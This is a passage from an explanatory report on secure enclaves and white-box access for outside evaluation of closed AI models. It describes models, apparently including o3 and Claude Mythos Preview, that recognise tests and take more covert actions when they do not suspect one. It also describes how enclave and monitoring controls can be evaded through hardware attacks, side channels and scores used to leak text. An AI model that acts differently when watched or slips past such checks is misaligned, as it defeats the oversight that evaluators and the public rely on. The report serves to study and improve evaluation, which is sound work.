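4. If they need to fit their code together, they exchange dummies. The evaluator sees a fake model that accepts the same kind of input, and the developer sees made-up questions in the right format.
5. Each uploads its real material over an encrypted connection. The cloud company can tell that data is moving but can't read it.
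6. Each reviews the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out. A program checks that the hidden lines use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should get it. It then shuts down, and the memory key disappears.

The check in step 6 lets each party approve code it cannot read. Normally neither would, because the code might copy that party's secrets. But even a secret design consists of simple operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that are public and harmless. A reviewer who knows that the hidden part contains only such operations doesn't need to know their order.

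### What the pilots proved

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for using data without seeing it, ran the first test of this kind in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used GPT-2, a public model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and five rows from a biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the model took only 71 seconds of that. Neither side risked exposing a real secret, and the evaluator could see the model's whole design.

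The pilots that Google announced on 27 August 2026 used model weights and test prompts that were actually secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had processed before, taken from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies.

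Google has not published the model's size. The AVERI test ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so if each parameter took two bytes, the model had fewer than 40 billion parameters, and "frontier-class" would overstate what was tested. The technical report doesn't give a score, the number of prompts or the cost of the run. The only cost on record is for development. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a grant of $10,943,400 over two years from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.

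The pilots showed that a leading developer's lawyers and security staff would accept such a test, and getting their agreement may have been harder than the engineering. Nobody has yet reported running such a test with a helpful-only model.

### Where enclaves fall short

AVERI had better protection than a contract alone would give, but it still had to trust Google. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) overstates what AVERI could check when it says the parties can verify cryptographically that the prompts and the model stay private. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against them. Here, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the enclave's signature. Some of Google's code also stayed hidden without passing the check in step 6, because rewriting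 it would have taken too much work. AVERI knew about these limits and accepted them.

The hardware can fail too. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from servers with the same Intel technology that Google's pilot relied on. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the cloud company has but thieves on the internet don't. The evaluator would be safer if the enclave ran on the servers of a company with no stake in the result, although the developer would then have to trust that company with its weights.

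Encryption slows the chip by less than 5 percent, according to its maker, NVIDIA. Model size is a bigger obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each needs 2,000 gigabytes for its parameters alone, which would fill 25 chips like the one in the pilot. The chips would have to exchange encrypted data, and the timing of those exchanges might reveal details of the model's design. *Frontier AI Auditing* concluded in January 2026 that enclave tests had to become much more efficient before they would suit leading models. Trask and colleagues now think the main delays come from legal agreements and code review. Both views may be right, since the pilots have shown only that a small model runs well on one chip. Standard agreements would shorten the paperwork, and NIST is working with OpenMined on research that NIST expects to inform voluntary standards.

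Results can also reveal secrets. AVERI decrypted the model's replies so that its staff could judge them. If the model were helpful-only and the questions were about weapons, the evaluator would then hold dangerous transcripts. The developer couldn't read the prompts, so it would not notice if the evaluator had added a request for attack software. With enough replies, a dishonest evaluator could train an open-weight model to imitate the secret one.

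The two sides could prevent most of this by agreeing that the enclave will release only a score. Hidden marking code could still leak text by encoding it in the score, so they should also limit the values it can take. A whole number from 0 to 200 carries less than 8 bits of information, about as much as one letter of text. A developer that receives only this number also learns nothing about which topics the test covers. But a program has to do the marking, so nobody can read an odd answer and decide whether it deserves credit.

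Tests of agents are harder to run in an enclave. An enclave can contain a simulated company network, and after the incidents of July 2026, the model's inability to reach the real internet is mostly an advantage. But if the model needs software for designing proteins, that software has to go inside too, and both parties have to approve its code. Training the model further would take much more memory than having it answer questions, and the pilots didn't attempt it.

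Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could even contain a dangerous model, because any tampering with the software would change the fingerprint and halt the test. This seems too hopeful, because the chip takes the fingerprint as each layer of software loads. A model that exploited a flaw in a program already running might not change the fingerprint.

### Looking inside the model

For some risks, evaluators may learn too little from a model's answers. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited o3's written reasoning, which a tester who can only send prompts cannot do. When it removed passages in which the model suspected a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When it inserted such passages, the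 rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't always enough either. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations and detected unspoken suspicion that it was being tested at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for suspicion the model stated. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to such suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

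Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to get activations, training access and versions with fewer safeguards, as well as the model's full reasoning. If a developer can make its model less suspicious of tests, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. It thinks outsiders should get whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. Apollo specialises in tests for deception and would benefit from these rules, but the o3 results are good evidence for them.

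The security objection is that the same data could help someone steal the model. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attackers used such data to recover parts of a model, and in some cases its weights. Apollo replies that sensitive tests could take place in isolated environments, but leaves the details to researchers. This answer is weak because the enclave pilots involved only a small model and ordinary questions.

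A better way is to bring the evaluator's program to the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe "de facto white-box" access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, in which evaluators can run any analysis on a model without copying its parameters. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 activations for every word. Sending them all to the evaluator would mean sending a million numbers per word. A program that checks for signs of deception could instead run on the developer's servers and return one number per reply, which would be of little use to a thief. Apollo's control over suspicion could also run there, with the evaluator switching it on and off remotely.

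This works when evaluators know what they are looking for. Researchers who are still working out how a model represents deception have to explore the raw activations, and they should probably do so at the developer's offices.

### An allocation for three users

Suppose three parties want to test a new closed model. An academic virologist has written 100 harmless questions about growing cells and wants to know whether the model gives sound advice. An accredited evaluator has the 200 secret virology questions and wants to measure the model's maximum capability. A government laboratory has classified questions about nuclear weapons.

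| User | Access tier | Setting | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | Part of AL1: the ordinary model with its biology filter off, up to 2,000 prompts | The developer's servers, over the internet | The developer keeps prompts and replies for 90 days |
| Accredited evaluator | AL2, including the helpful-only model, for at least 20 business days | An enclave for the secret questions; the developer's servers for training experiments | The developer sees times and prompt counts; an independent steward can open an encrypted record of the text |
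| Government laboratory | AL3, for as long as the test requires | An enclave in a classified facility, with no internet connection | The full record stays in the facility, where a cleared auditor from another agency can read it |

The academic doesn't need a helpful-only model, because the ordinary one is unlikely to refuse harmless questions once the filter is off. She has nothing to hide from the developer, so an ordinary log is enough. If the developer turns her down, she should be able to appeal to the steward.

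The accredited evaluator's questions have to stay secret, but somebody must be able to investigate if the developer suspects misuse. Both sides approve the enclave's software beforehand, so they can have it keep a record that only the steward can decrypt, and only after the developer gives a written reason. The training experiments can use data that the evaluator doesn't mind showing. Until enclaves can run the largest models, the evaluator will have to send its questions to the developer's servers and rely on the developer's promise not to store them. It might reasonably hold back the most dangerous questions.

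Of the three, only the government laboratory needs a copy on its premises, because its questions are classified. The developer could deliver the weights encrypted and send a cleared employee with the key for each session, and the enclave would decrypt them only in its own protected memory. The laboratory would then store a file it couldn't open by itself, which is closer to access than to custody. The developer would have to trust the hardware and the guards, and officials with physical control of the machine could attempt an attack like TEE.fail. The laboratory would also need sound test software of its own. UK AISI announced security changes to its evaluations on 1 October 2026 and acknowledged that work remained.

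The logs could be as hazardous as the test sets, so the steward and the laboratory should delete the logged text once the time for disputing a result has passed.
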